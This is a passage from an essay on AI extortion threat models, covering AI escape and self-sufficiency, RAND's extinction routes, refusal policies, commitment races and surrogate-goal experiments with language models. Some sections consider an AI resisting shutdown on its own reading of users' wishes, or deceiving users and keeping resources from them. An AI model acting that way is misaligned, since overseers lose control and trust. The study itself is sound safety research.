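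If an AI depends on human infrastructure, humans could also attack that infrastructure, either in retaliation or first. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that data centres are easy to sabotage and hard to protect. They write that a state could disable one by bribing or threatening staff, launching hidden cyberattacks or firing missiles, and that nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles. Burying one would make construction take three to five times as long and raise the total cost into the hundreds of billions, and insiders and hackers would still be a risk.

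They were writing about countries sabotaging each other's AI projects. A rival's project has a known location, but an escaped AI might have copies in many places, including data centres that people rely on for other things. The authors are much less hopeful about an escaped AI. They say that if even one powerful system gets out, there may be no way to regain control, and they describe it using robots to gain a physical foothold and slowly rebuilding infrastructure for itself. So the vulnerability of data centres is a good reason to doubt a threat from an AI whose hardware people can find, but a weaker one if the AI has already spread.

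### How soon machines could do without people

Cotra (2026) proposes in *Self-sufficient AI* to watch for the point at which a population of AI systems could survive and grow indefinitely without humans. She thinks AI could plausibly reach that point within five to ten years. These systems would need to run their own mines, power plants, chip factories and repair shops, with robots doing all the physical work.

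The journalist Timothy B. Lee expects it to take much longer. In a joint interview, Cotra and Lee, in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, gave these estimates:

| | Ajeya Cotra | Timothy B. Lee |
|---|---|---|
| When AI could sustain itself | More likely than not within 10 years | Median of 50 years, less than 10% within 20 years |
| Main obstacle for robots | Probably their intelligence | Their hands, durability, energy use and repair costs |
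| Unwritten knowledge in industry | AI can train on it or work it out by experiment | Could take decades to recover if the experts disappeared |

Lee also gives a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens. His doubts come from reporting on robots that seemed nearly ready and then spread slowly. Six years before the interview, he wrote that sidewalk delivery robots seemed about to be everywhere. The company making them has grown a lot since then, but they still aren't everywhere. After the first robot that can do what a human body does, he expects it to take another 10 to 20 years to reach the hundreds of millions that would be needed. He thinks that for most jobs it will stay cheaper to have a machine do 95% to 99% of the work and hire a person for the rest.

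Cotra replies that AI companies already want more chips than the factories can make, so there will be strong commercial pressure to automate chip production. She also takes seriously the possibility that very intelligent AI systems could skip humanoid robots and develop tiny self-replicating machines, partly based on biology. Lee thinks that would take decades.

Neither Cotra nor Lee claims to have measured how close AI is to self-sufficiency. Cotra says she would like someone to map every step of AI production, count the people it needs and track the number over time. She guesses that sustaining the current AI population takes tens of millions of people, and Lee agrees.

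The number of people an AI needs matters more for extortion than when that number reaches zero. Lee thinks that AI systems could run a society a decade or more before robots could replace everyone, with people wearing cameras and earpieces and doing physical work as instructed, though he hopes nobody would put up with it. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* gives the same order, because AI-directed human labour needs only smarter software and so should come before fully autonomous robot factories. An AI that needed ten thousand workers could threaten everyone else and offer those workers safety. Cotra says of takeovers that a small number of coerced people or willing defectors becomes very important once the AI needs only hundreds or thousands of people.

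Lee doubts that the AI could reach a point where it still needed people but only thousands of them. A mine in Chile needs someone on site, and similar jobs are scattered all over the world. If he is right, widespread damage to Earth would remain very dangerous for the AI until quite late in the process. Cotra's view implies that dependence on human industry may protect people for only another decade or so.

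### RAND's study of extinction

An AI that could survive the ruin of Earth would still have to be able to cause it. RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025) examines whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone, not whether it would want to. Michael Vermeer, who led the project, described its method in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He and his two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because they thought humans were too adaptable, numerous and spread out. They then tried to disprove it.

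They examined three routes:

- **Nuclear war.** They found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction by this route. Even if every warhead were launched, some people would probably survive.
- **Engineered pathogens.** According to the passages of the report quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), they could not determine whether this was a likely extinction risk but could not rule it out. People would isolate themselves, and a plague that killed 99.99% of humanity would still leave more than 800,000 survivors.
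- **Malicious geoengineering.** They judged that deliberate heating of the planet could be a true extinction threat and might disprove their hypothesis. They were unsure what AI would contribute to it. Ordinary climate change, even if AI sped it up, would not be enough.

They concluded that none of this could happen by accident. They thought an AI would fail unless it aimed at extinction, controlled key physical systems, kept working without human maintainers, and persuaded or deceived people for long enough to avoid being stopped. In the pathogen scenario, the infrastructure that AI currently depends on "would almost certainly shut down" once enough people had died.

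The study supports doubts about a sudden threat of total extinction from an AI like today's. It doesn't give a probability, and an outcome it fails to rule out could be quite likely or extremely unlikely. It also considers each route to extinction mostly on its own, although it notes that a capable attacker might combine several, and that a society that had already collapsed would be more vulnerable to the next disaster.

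Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objects that an AI already in control could take as long as it needed to cause human extinction. That may be true, but such an AI would have little need to bargain. The obstacles RAND describes matter most while humans can still resist, which is also when an AI would have a reason to make threats.

### Why leverage needs much less than extinction

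RAND set aside catastrophes that would leave survivors, but an extortionist doesn't need to be able to kill everyone. A nuclear war that killed billions could fall short of the study's standard for extinction and would still alarm most governments. An AI could also threaten harvests, fisheries or the climate of one region. Most people would concede something to prevent any of these.

The AI may even gain more from a smaller threat, because people are more likely to believe it. Suppose the AI threatens total ruin, and the human side thinks there is a 2% chance that it could and would go through with it. By the earlier formula, the human side should give up to about 2 units. If the human side would instead lose only 9 of its 99 units, but thinks the chance is 50%, it should give up to 4.5.

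Limited damage would also avoid several of the difficulties RAND identified. The AI wouldn't have to hunt down isolated survivors. It could keep the people and power plants it needed, and would have to hide its preparations only until it was ready to make the demand. But it would still need control over some dangerous physical system, and it would have to reveal itself while humans could still retaliate, which someone secretly planning extinction would avoid for as long as possible.

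Ecological damage can spread further than planned. Failed harvests could bring down governments and disrupt the trade that supplies chip factories, so carrying out even a partial threat might endanger an AI that depends on the human economy. The AI would have to be confident that it could hurt people badly without breaking that economy.

### When the threat would be most believable

The threat would be easiest to believe after the AI can survive without human industry and before humans can survive without Earth. Before this period, the total ruin of Earth would probably destroy the AI too. After it, losing Earth would still be terrible, but the human side would have people, knowledge and industry elsewhere.

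Cotra estimates that the period could begin in the mid-2030s. Lee estimates that it is more likely to begin in the 2070s, if at all. Its end is harder to date. A human settlement that could survive without Earth would need nearly everything a self-sufficient AI needs, including mines, power, factories and spare parts. It would also need air, food, medicine and enough people to keep going for generations. AI will therefore probably become self-sufficient before any such settlement exists.

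The gap could still be short. If human-aligned AI systems have the same robots and factories, they could use them to build places where people can live, and the length of the gap would depend partly on how early that work starts. But robots don't solve every problem of keeping people healthy and having children far from Earth, and no settlement off the planet can yet survive without supplies from it.

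Extortion would also become harder to distinguish from war during this period. An AI that no longer needed people might want their land and energy, and would then have a reason to ruin Earth however humans responded.

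## The view that the human side should refuse every such demand

An extortionist AI threatens Earth to get something. If it knows that the human side will refuse, a threat can only leave it worse off, so it has no reason to make one. On this view, the best defence is a policy of never conceding, which the AI learns about before it decides whether to threaten.

The argument holds even if the AI isn't bluffing. An AI that always carries out its threats loses something whenever someone refuses, so it should threaten only people who are likely enough to give in.

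### How likely a concession has to be

*Factors of extortion scenarios* gives an example in which Alice and Bob each have $10,000. Alice can press a button that wipes out everything Bob has, but pressing it costs her $500. She demands $1,000 from Bob not to press it.

Suppose Alice always presses the button after a refusal. She gains $1,000 if Bob concedes and loses $500 if he refuses, so the threat pays on average only if she thinks he is more than one-third likely to concede. In general, let $D$ be what the threatener gains from a concession, $c$ what it loses by carrying out the threat, and $q$ the chance of a concession. The threat pays when $qD$ is greater than $(1-q)c$, which means when

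$$q > \frac{c}{D + c}.$$

An AI that owns 1 unit out of 100 and demands an even split would gain 49 units if the human side conceded. If it would lose its 1 unit by ruining Earth after a refusal, it gains on average from making the threat only when the chance of a concession is above 1/50, or 2%. To deter this AI, the human side must convince it that the chance of refusal is at least 98%.

| AI owns | AI demands a total of | Loss from carrying out the threat | Threat pays if the chance of concession exceeds |
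|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| 1 | 50 | 1 | 2% |
| 1 | 50 | 0.1 | 0.2% |
| 40 | 50 | 40 | 80% |

An AI with little to lose is the hardest to deter. An AI that owns 40 units needs to be confident of a concession before it risks them, but a small chance is enough for one that owns a single unit. The AI in the fourth row would keep most of its unit after ruining Earth. This made almost no difference to the AI's share under Nash's bargaining solution, but here it cuts the threshold to about a tenth. If the AI would lose nothing by carrying out the threat, any chance of a concession is enough to make the threat worthwhile.

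The formula also allows a policy slightly softer than always refusing. *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* suggests conceding at random, but rarely enough that the AI still can't expect to gain from threats. The human side could agree nearly half the time to a demand that would double the AI's single unit, but less than one time in fifty to an even split. If the AI threatened Earth to get an even split anyway, the softer policy would almost never save Earth.

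### Refusing after the threat has arrived

Refusal is much harder to defend once the AI has made its threat. Under causal decision theory, an agent should compare the future effects of its possible actions, so it should give in if the threat is credible and the demand is bearable. An AI that expects the human side to reason this way has a strong incentive to threaten it.

Refusing can be the right choice under two other decision theories. In updateless decision theory, which the researcher Wei Dai proposed, an agent follows the policy that would have looked best before it learned what situation it was in. In functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) developed, an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere, including in other agents' predictions of it. An agent following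 either theory may refuse a threat because agents who refuse receive fewer threats.

Newcomb's problem shows how this works. A predictor puts $1,000 in one box, and puts $1 million in another only if it predicts that the player will leave the first box behind. Soares points out in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* that the player should take only the second box if the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. If whoever filled the boxes made no prediction, the player should take both.

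Soares was answering people who hoped that an AI using such a theory would be kind to humans. He argues that it would cooperate only with agents whose behaviour depended on its own. His post is about trade, but the same condition applies to threats. A policy of refusing them protects Earth only if the AI's decision to threaten depends on what it expects humans to do.

The AI also has to be able to tell who would really refuse. Soares thinks humans couldn't judge an AI in a similar way, because a treacherous AI could make itself look like an honest one. The AI faces a milder version of this problem with governments. A government that would give in has good reason to announce that it never would, so an announcement alone shouldn't convince the AI.

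Many philosophers don't accept functional decision theory. *On Functional Decision Theory*, by a philosopher who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, argues that their account is wrong. But the case for refusal doesn't depend on their theory, because anyone who can bind themselves to refuse before a threat arrives gets the same protection, even if they would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

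### Who else is watching

Refusing works less well if the threatener has other targets. In *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters*, Stuart Armstrong, who writes about AI safety, imagines an extortionist with twenty targets. If one refuses, the extortionist can carry out the threat against it to frighten the other nineteen into giving in, and so might even hope for a refusal.

If attacking one target brings in $R$ from the others, the threatener loses $c - R$ from a refusal instead of $c$. When $R$ is larger than $c$, the threatener gains even by threatening someone who is certain to refuse.

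If an AI ruined all of Earth, nobody would be left to learn from the example. But it could ruin one region and then make demands of the others. Being divided into 99 independent groups helped the human side in Taylor's argument about coalitions, but here it would let the AI make an example of one group to intimidate the other 98.

Armstrong finds that the incentives reverse when many extortionists face a single target, as when a government refuses to negotiate with terrorists. Giving in to one group would encourage the others, and none of them has another target to impress by carrying out its threat. This gives the human groups a good reason to adopt a shared policy.

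Armstrong thinks that when one threatener faces one target, as in the Cold War, there is no best way to behave and much depends on individual decisions and personalities. A single unaligned AI facing a united human side would be in this position. Uniting would therefore remove the AI's reason to make examples of people, but wouldn't guarantee that refusal worked.

### Threateners that commit first

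The AI may commit to carrying out its threat before the human side has committed to refusing. Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The "Commitment Races" problem* that agents that choose actions only for their expected consequences are bullies, because they threaten anyone likely to give in, and cowards, because they give in to credible threats regardless of how those threats came about.

His example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers race toward each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel forces the other to swerve. Each driver therefore wants to commit first, although both would make better commitments if they took longer to think. If both throw away their steering wheels without seeing the other do it, they crash.

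A side commits "first" if the other side learns of its commitment before making its own, as with Schelling's burned bridge. If people have already committed to refusing when they learn that the AI has committed to carrying out its threat, Earth is ruined.

Supporters of refusal answer that the human side should refuse even when the AI has already committed itself to the threat. If the AI did so because it predicted a concession, being known to refuse would have prevented the threat. The discussion under *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* compares threateners that don't act on such a prediction to boulders. Updateless and functional decision theory both recommend getting out of a boulder's way if doing so doesn't cause anyone to throw more.

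The right response depends on why the AI committed itself to carrying out its threat, which the human side might never find out. Two AIs could have identical weapons and identical code for using them, yet one might have committed itself because it expected a concession, while the other would have done so anyway. An AI that hoped for a concession would try to look like the second kind.

Two agents that both intend to resist bullying can also end up fighting. *The Commitment Races problem* describes a hypothetical AI that treats any demand above Nash's bargaining solution as bullying, and another that uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of its largest possible gain.

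In the earlier example, the human side's utility is the square root of its share, and ruin would leave it with nothing and the unaligned AI with 1 unit. Nash's solution gives the human side 33 units, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives it about 37.8. If the unaligned AI has bound itself to punish any demand above 33, and the human-aligned AI has bound itself to accept nothing below 37.8, they will go to war over less than 5 units.

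To make such disagreements less dangerous, Yudkowsky proposed that a negotiator sometimes accept a demand it considers unfair, but not often enough for the other side to gain by asking for more than its fair share. Here, the human side would accept the AI's demand for 67 units slightly less than 93% of the time. That is much better than certain war, but it still leaves about a 7% chance that Earth is ruined over a small disagreement about fairness, whereas in ordinary trade the same rule would risk only a lost sale.

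Kokotajlo wasn't certain that commitment races would be a big problem, but in a note added in 2020 he called them one of the most important things to think about. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* claimed in 2025 that a superintelligent AI could resist this kind of pressure by not simulating its opponent until it had made its own commitment. Its author then found a potentially fatal flaw and retreated to the weaker claim that the proposal might keep a small overlap between two sides' demands from causing a disaster.

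Intelligence alone may not prevent the problem. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* points out that a strategy can be the best choice given what an agent knows and still turn out badly. Two very capable agents would both regret a war, but each might have had good reason to risk it.

Commitment races also threaten the plan of gathering flexible influence and deciding later how to use it. In the comments on *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Wei Dai suggested that an agent may have to make some highly consequential decisions before it has done much thinking, and that the human side can't put them off while it competes for resources. Lukas Finnveden replied that most thinking, such as designing better cooling for computers, is harmless because it reveals little about how other agents bargain. He suggested that people could bar their competitive AI from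 some kinds of bargaining and later replace it with one that hadn't learned what the first one had. His proposal concerned bargaining with distant civilisations, though, and it would be hard to avoid learning about a threat from an AI on the same planet.

### What a mistake would cost

An extortionist could wrongly expect a target to give in when the target is committed to refusing. If the extortionist then carried out its threat, Earth would be destroyed and the policy of refusing would have achieved nothing.

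That possibility alone doesn't show that refusing is a bad policy. Suppose a human side known to concede would certainly face a demand for an even split and end up with 50 units. A human side known to refuse would keep its 99 units unless the AI threatened it by mistake, in which case it would lose everything. If utility equals the number of units kept, refusing is better when the chance of such a mistake is below about 49.5%.

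People who mainly care about survival should be less willing to accept that risk. If the human side's utility is the square root of its share, refusing is better only when the chance of a mistake is below about 29%. If utility is the share raised to the power of one tenth, the limit is about 7%. These people would therefore find the policy hardest to accept, though they also have the greatest need for the AI to believe they would follow it.

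These figures assume that the AI makes only one demand, so they may overstate the case for conceding. Refusing becomes more attractive if conceding leads to a second demand, but the comparison is still valid if meeting the first demand would end the danger for good.

Refusal also can't deter an agent that wants the destruction for its own sake. Wei Dai pointed out to Christiano that some humans want to kill everyone, for instance to end suffering, and could build AIs with that goal. Christiano agreed that people who want a barren universe have an advantage. Such an agent gains by ruining Earth, so $c$ is negative and the agent benefits from making the threat even if nobody ever concedes.

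The human side might still want to make a deal with an agent that actually wants to destroy Earth, if the agent would accept something else instead. Its offer to leave Earth alone would be closer to a trade, since it would have destroyed Earth even with no one to bargain with. But an extortionist could exploit this exception by pretending to want destruction, or by changing its own goals so that it really did.

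### Telling extortion from trade

A rule against giving in to extortion needs a definition of extortion. In *Extortion and trade negotiations*, Armstrong compares what happens after a threat with a default, meaning what would have happened if nobody had made one. His conditions for extortion are:

- Surrender is the best outcome for the threatener.
- Surrender leaves the target worse off than the default.
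- Carrying out the threat leaves the threatener worse off than backing down or never having made it.
- Carrying out the threat also leaves the target worse off than the default.

Ordinary bargaining involves threats too, because each side implicitly threatens to walk away. But walking away usually leaves the other side where it started.

The two sides may disagree about what the default is. In the Cuban missile crisis, Americans thought the default was a Cuba without nuclear missiles. The Soviet Union thought the default allowed countries to station missiles on their allies' territory, as the United States was doing in Turkey. Armstrong also describes negotiators who claim they would gladly keep the peace but can't control their army without a concession. An unaligned AI could say the same about its copies and ask for money to restrain them.

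A firm refusal policy could therefore go wrong if it defines threats too narrowly or too broadly. If the definition is too narrow, the AI can present its demands as fees for helping to protect Earth. If it is too broad, the human side may turn down useful trades or refuse to pay to prevent harm that would have happened anyway.

Some researchers have tried to avoid this difficulty by designing rules for dividing gains that don't reward threats. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* examines standard solutions for groups that can pay each other. These solutions work out each group's share through a contest in which each group tries to maximise its own payoff minus its opponents'. This rewards a threat against Earth, just as Nash's threat game did.

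The same line of work led to the ROSE value, short for Random-Order Surplus Extraction. In its simplest version, Bob chooses an action and Alice can only pay him. If Bob's best option for himself is worth \$41 to him, Alice offers him a package worth \$41.01 to take the action that creates the most total value, and she keeps the rest.

Bob gains nothing from a button that would hurt Alice, because pressing it wouldn't raise his best payoff above \$41. If Bob is the AI and Alice is the human side, the AI does best by leaving Earth alone and keeping its 1 unit, so the human side keeps almost exactly 99 units.

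A proof shows that no other rule satisfies five conditions in this simple case. One condition is that adding options to destroy other players' payoffs changes nothing, so the proof assumes resistance to threats from the start. It shows what a threat-resistant agreement would look like, but doesn't give an AI a reason to accept one.

The ROSE value is also weaker against conditional threats, which hurt the target only if it refuses a demand. Its general version averages the results when different players move first. If the AI moves first and can ruin Earth after any response except total surrender, it gets practically all 100 units. If the human side moves first and makes no threat of its own, the AI keeps 1. The average is 50.5 units, as much as the AI got from the same threat under Nash's bargaining solution.

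Threats against Earth are conditional in this way. The inventor of the ROSE value recognised the weakness and later reported a different rule that avoids it, but much of the work on that rule remained unfinished.

### Firm systems and frightened people

The human side's AI systems would be dealing with people afraid of dying. If a system does whatever its users tell it, the extortionist only has to predict whether the users will order it to give in. To deter a demand for an even split, the users would have to convince the extortionist that they were at least 98% likely to refuse while their families were in danger. Stating a policy of refusal wouldn't be enough if everyone expected them to abandon it.

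Christiano noted that if an aligned AI defines its values as whatever a certain person wants, an attacker can change what the AI does by changing what that person wants. He was writing about persuasion, but a frightening threat can have the same effect.

A system that refused to hand anything over, even when its users begged it to, would be harder to extort. But it would also be less corrigible, a term researchers at MIRI use for systems that tolerate or help their programmers' attempts to correct them or shut them down. If the system mistook a fair offer for extortion, or misjudged the threatening AI's willingness to carry out a threat, its users might be unable to stop it.

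Wei Dai and Christiano debated a broader version of this conflict in the comments on *The strategy-stealing assumption*. Dai saw a "fundamental tension" between respecting users' short-term preferences and competing successfully over the long run. He argued that people make mistakes an ideal strategist would avoid, and that an AI that respects those mistakes will do worse, especially if unaligned AIs can exploit them. He compared this to playing chess against a superhuman AI. The user might know that the opponent was gaining better positions, but could do nothing about it without handing every decision to an AI that simply tried to win.

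Christiano replied that by short-term preferences he meant requests such as making money while keeping the user in control of it, or gaining flexible influence for later use, rather than detailed instructions. The AI would interpret these requests according to what the user would want after careful reflection, so it could use strategies the user would never have thought of.

Dai then asked what would happen if the user tried to shut the system down, but the system believed that the user, on reflection, would want it to keep running. It might resist, which a corrigible system in MIRI's sense wouldn't do. Christiano answered that his definition didn't require people to want corrigibility in every case, but that it might be wise to enforce it anyway to protect against error.

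This disagreement matters for a refusal policy because users might change their minds under threat. They might calmly decide in advance that their AI should never give in, then beg it to comply once Earth was in danger. An AI that followed their reflective preferences could stick to the earlier decision, but so could an AI that had misunderstood them. Enforcing corrigibility would protect people from that misunderstanding, but it would also let an extortionist exploit their fear.

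Letting the system refuse only orders to pay an extortionist, while still obeying orders to shut down, would not solve this. Frightened users could shut it down and hand over the resources themselves. To prevent that, the system would have to keep the resources out of their reach or resist being turned off.

People could instead slow their own decisions, for example by requiring several governments to agree and then wait a week before making any large concession. This would make a concession less likely without giving an AI the final decision. But if the extortionist set a one-day deadline, the delay would amount to a refusal only if the governments could not waive it. If a committee could waive the rule in an emergency, the extortionist would have a better than 2% chance of getting a concession in almost any real emergency.

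## The view that threats should be redirected or made unattractive by sharing

A policy of refusal works only if people keep to it while an AI threatens Earth. Some researchers have looked for ways to protect people who might give in. One is to make human-aligned AI systems care about something worthless, so that an extortionist threatens that instead of Earth. Another is to give the unaligned AI a share of the world's resources before it makes any threat, so that it has something to lose.

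### A harmless target

Caspar Oesterheld proposed redirecting threats in unpublished work at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) in 2016, according to CLR's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. A year later his colleague Tobias Baumann published the first account of the idea and named it a surrogate goal.

In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann imagines that Alice wants money but cares more about staying alive, so Bob can threaten to kill her unless she pays him. She changes her goals so that she also cares intensely about preventing a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across from existing. Bob can now threaten to make the sphere instead. If she refuses to pay and he carries out this threat, he makes the sphere and Alice stays alive.

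Alice may still pay, since she now dreads the sphere. The surrogate goal protects her life when a threat fails, but it doesn't protect her money. For it to work, several conditions have to hold:

- **Bob believes in the change.** If he thinks Alice is pretending to care about spheres, he'll go back to threatening her life. Advanced AI systems might prove such a change by letting others run faithful simulations of them.
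- **The change leaves Bob about as well off.** If it makes threats less profitable, he has a reason to punish Alice for making it, and he would aim the punishment at her life. If it makes threats more profitable, she'll face more of them.
- **Alice responds to both threats in the same way.** If she would pay to save her life but not to prevent the sphere, Bob will threaten her life.
- **Bob can't easily combine the two threats.** A goal of preventing murders would be a bad substitute, because a threat to kill Alice would target both goals at once.

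The new goal also mustn't distract Alice from her other goals. Baumann chose an object that almost never occurs by chance. He also suggested a goal that activates only when someone makes a threat, but then Alice needs a reliable way to tell threats from trade.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had a similar idea independently, thought it failed because an agent that adopted a surrogate goal wouldn't want to keep it. Once Alice really cares about spheres, she has a reason to protect them with another surrogate goal, or to delete the first. Baumann replied that Alice could bind herself to keep the new goal. An updateless agent wouldn't need to change its goals, because it could follow a policy of taking threats about spheres seriously.

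### Safe Pareto improvements

A Pareto improvement is a change that leaves nobody worse off. It is safe if nobody would be worse off no matter how the original conflict would have gone, so the parties can accept it without agreeing on who would have won.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) gives the example of two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want a desert where geologists have found oil. Each parliament leaves the decision to a commission whose judgement it trusts. Each commission chooses whether to demand the desert and whether to raise an army. An unarmed country is at the mercy of an armed one, so both commissions raise armies. If both also demand the desert, the countries fight a devastating war.

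The parliaments can avoid the war by forbidding both commissions from raising an army and telling them to treat a clash between two unarmed demands as if it were the war. In the table, Aliceland's payoff comes first.

| Who demands the desert | Payoffs with armies | Payoffs the commissions now pursue | What the countries now get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
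| Only Bobbesia | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The commissions face the same numbers as before, so they should make the same choices, but a clash now does no harm. This assumes that the commissions never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. Each parliament's instructions also have to depend on the other's, because otherwise one country could send an army against an unarmed neighbour.

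If each commission demanded the desert a quarter of the time, which is the game's only symmetric equilibrium, war would break out one time in 16. The new instructions would raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. The parliaments can see that neither country can lose from the new instructions without knowing these odds.

In a later version of the idea, the players keep their own goals and settle the conflict through a symbolic game. They might write their moves on paper, reveal them at the same time, and be bound to act on the result. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, apply this to a form of Chicken in which a crash costs each driver 9. Letting the drivers pay each other moves every payoff halfway toward 5, so a crash costs each driver only 2. The payoffs keep their relative positions, so neither driver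 has a reason to play differently.

This version doesn't work for the earlier example, in which the AI owns 1 of 100 units. The split is 99 to 1 if the AI makes no threat and 50 to 50 if its threat succeeds. Both splits use all 100 units, so improving either one for one side makes it worse for the other, and their payoffs therefore have to stay fixed. But a rescaling that leaves two different payoffs fixed can't change any of the others, so ruin has to stay as bad as it was.

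Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove a general result of this kind for two-player games. They also describe a way around it, in which the players sell an outsider a contract whose value depends on the result of the symbolic game. This works for nearly any game in which the players' total payoff isn't fixed. But if humans and the AI own everything between them, there is no outsider to buy the contract.

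The desert example avoids the problem because the commissions pursue payoffs that differ from what their countries really get. For Earth, this means the people living on it can't bargain for themselves and need representatives that treat a harmless event as a catastrophe.

### Experiments with language models

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tried to make language models behave like such representatives. They chose burning the threatener's own money as the harmless event. In one of their 101 test cases, a fraudulent company threatens to pay to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant owner unless he buys a listing in its directory. In the substitute version, the company threatens to burn the same amount of cash. A model with a working surrogate goal should give in to both threats equally often.

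The researchers compared four methods:

1. **Prompting.** They explained surrogate goals to the model and told it to adopt one.
2. **Fine-tuning.** They trained the model further on examples, so that it would respond to substitute threats as it had responded to ordinary ones.
3. **Three steps.** One prompt asked the model whether a text contained a substitute threat. If so, a second asked it to rewrite the text as the corresponding ordinary threat. A third, which didn't mention surrogate goals, asked for a response to the rewritten text.
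4. **Three steps with training.** This was the same procedure, but with a model trained to do the rewriting.

They kept the three steps separate because a model that knew it was facing a substitute threat would also know that its user was in no real danger, and so might be less willing to give in.

For each case, they sampled 20 answers to estimate the probability that the model would give in. They compared this probability for the substitute threat, after applying a method, with the original probability for the ordinary threat. They measured the average squared difference between the two, corrected for sampling noise. A true value of 0.001 would mean a typical difference of about 3 percentage points.

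Fine-tuning matched the responses best, the three-step method was almost as good, and prompting did much worse. This order was the same across the tested models. For GPT-3.5, though, the three-step result covers only 55 of the 101 cases, because the model often refused to rewrite threats. Training GPT-3.5 on its own earlier answers worked better than training it on answers from the more capable GPT-4.

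The three-step method had the fewest side effects. The researchers wrote 1,216 further cases in which a model could stop money from burning but nobody was making a threat. One danger was that a model would waste its user's resources campaigning against artists who burn banknotes. Under the three-step method, models changed their behaviour in these cases by at most 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model. The change was a little over 5 points with prompting, about 9 with fine-tuning, and more than 10 with prompting when the model wasn't allowed to reason before answering.

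They also tested pointless threats, such as a threat to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas. Fine-tuning and the three-step method generally didn't make models more likely to give in to these, while the results of prompting varied by model. Fine-tuning and the three-step method had little or no effect on scores in standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. Prompting made Claude 3 Opus score much lower, mostly because it refused more questions, but had no such effect on GPT-4.

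These results show that the target's half of the idea can work in simple cases. The experiments didn't include a threatener that could choose between the two threats, so they don't show that anyone would redirect a threat. The models had only two possible responses, and every ordinary threat had an obvious substitute. In early trials, some models never gave in to threats and others gave in to pointless threats as often as to real ones, so the researchers had to shape the models' ordinary behaviour with prompts telling them to resist silly threats and yield to very effective ones. The trained models date from 2023 and 2024, so newer systems might follow a simple prompt much better.

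Oesterheld and colleagues point out that matching becomes harder when a threat affects bystanders or the target can take countermeasures. Both conditions apply to threats against Earth. Ruining Earth would harm everyone, and people could prepare by storing food and building shelters, but nobody would prepare that way for a threat to burn banknotes.

### What it would take to redirect a threat against Earth

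For a surrogate goal to protect Earth, all of the following would have to be true:

- The unaligned AI is an extortionist and doesn't want Earth ruined for its own sake.
- It can check that the human side's AI systems really have the surrogate goal.
- Harming the substitute would cost it about as much as ruining Earth.
- Everyone who might pay to save Earth has adopted a matching substitute.
- The human side is as likely to make a concession to save the substitute as to save Earth.

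The last condition is the hardest to meet, because people still need Earth after their AI adopts a surrogate goal. Suppose the unaligned AI demands an even split and would lose its 1 unit by carrying out either threat. If the chance of a concession is $q$, it gains $50q - 1$ units on average from making the threat. If people would give in 40% of the time to save Earth but only 10% of the time to save the substitute, the unaligned AI will threaten Earth, because it gains 19 units on average from that threat and only 4 from threatening the substitute.

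Reducing the AI's loss from harming the substitute would do little to close this gap. If the AI lost only half a unit by doing so, threatening the substitute with a 10% chance of a concession would be as attractive as threatening Earth with a 10.9% chance. The change would also make extortion easier, since threatening the substitute would be worthwhile whenever the chance of a concession was above about 1%, instead of 2%.

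The three-step method got models to treat both threats alike by hiding from the responding model which one it faced. A human-aligned AI could do the same to its users by telling them that Earth was in danger when it wasn't, but that would be lying to the people it serves.

The users would otherwise have to let the AI decide and accept the result. They might watch it hand over 49 units to stop someone burning money, which most people would take for a malfunction. Like a refusal policy, this method would fail if the users could switch the AI off or pay for Earth's safety themselves. But a refusal policy only has to stop frightened people from conceding, whereas this method also has to stop people who aren't frightened from refusing.

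The human side could instead make its AI slightly less willing to give in to threats against Earth than to threats against the substitute. Oesterheld and colleagues mention this as a way to steer threats toward the substitute. It would give the extortionist a positive reason to switch, but it would again work only if the AI's decision was final.

It is also difficult to make the substitute as hard to threaten as the original goal. Almost any AI can burn money, including many that couldn't hurt Earth, so a careless choice of substitute would create new extortionists. Baumann recommends tying the substitute to the original goal, so that both become easier or harder to threaten under the same circumstances. For example, the human side's AI could care about burned money only if the threatener had shown that it could also have ruined Earth. But then an extortionist would have to build a weapon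 that could ruin Earth to be taken seriously, and the weapon would remain dangerous in a war or an accident. In a follow-up, *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann also notes that neither side will usually know exactly how attractive the two threats are to the other.

Everyone needs to take part, as an example about Alice's family illustrates. If her relatives also want her to live, but each of them adopts a different substitute, Bob may prefer to threaten her life because that puts pressure on all of them at once. A threat against Earth also puts pressure on every government at once. Even if one country's AI adopted a surrogate goal perfectly, the extortionist would still threaten Earth, because the other countries might give in.

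If all this could be arranged, the benefit would be large. Suppose that the unaligned AI always carries out its threat after a refusal, and that the human side gives in half the time. The human side then averages 25 units if the threat is against Earth, and 74.5 if it is against a worthless substitute. The unaligned AI still gets an even split half the time, so the human side would need some other way to protect its resources.

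### Giving the AI something to lose

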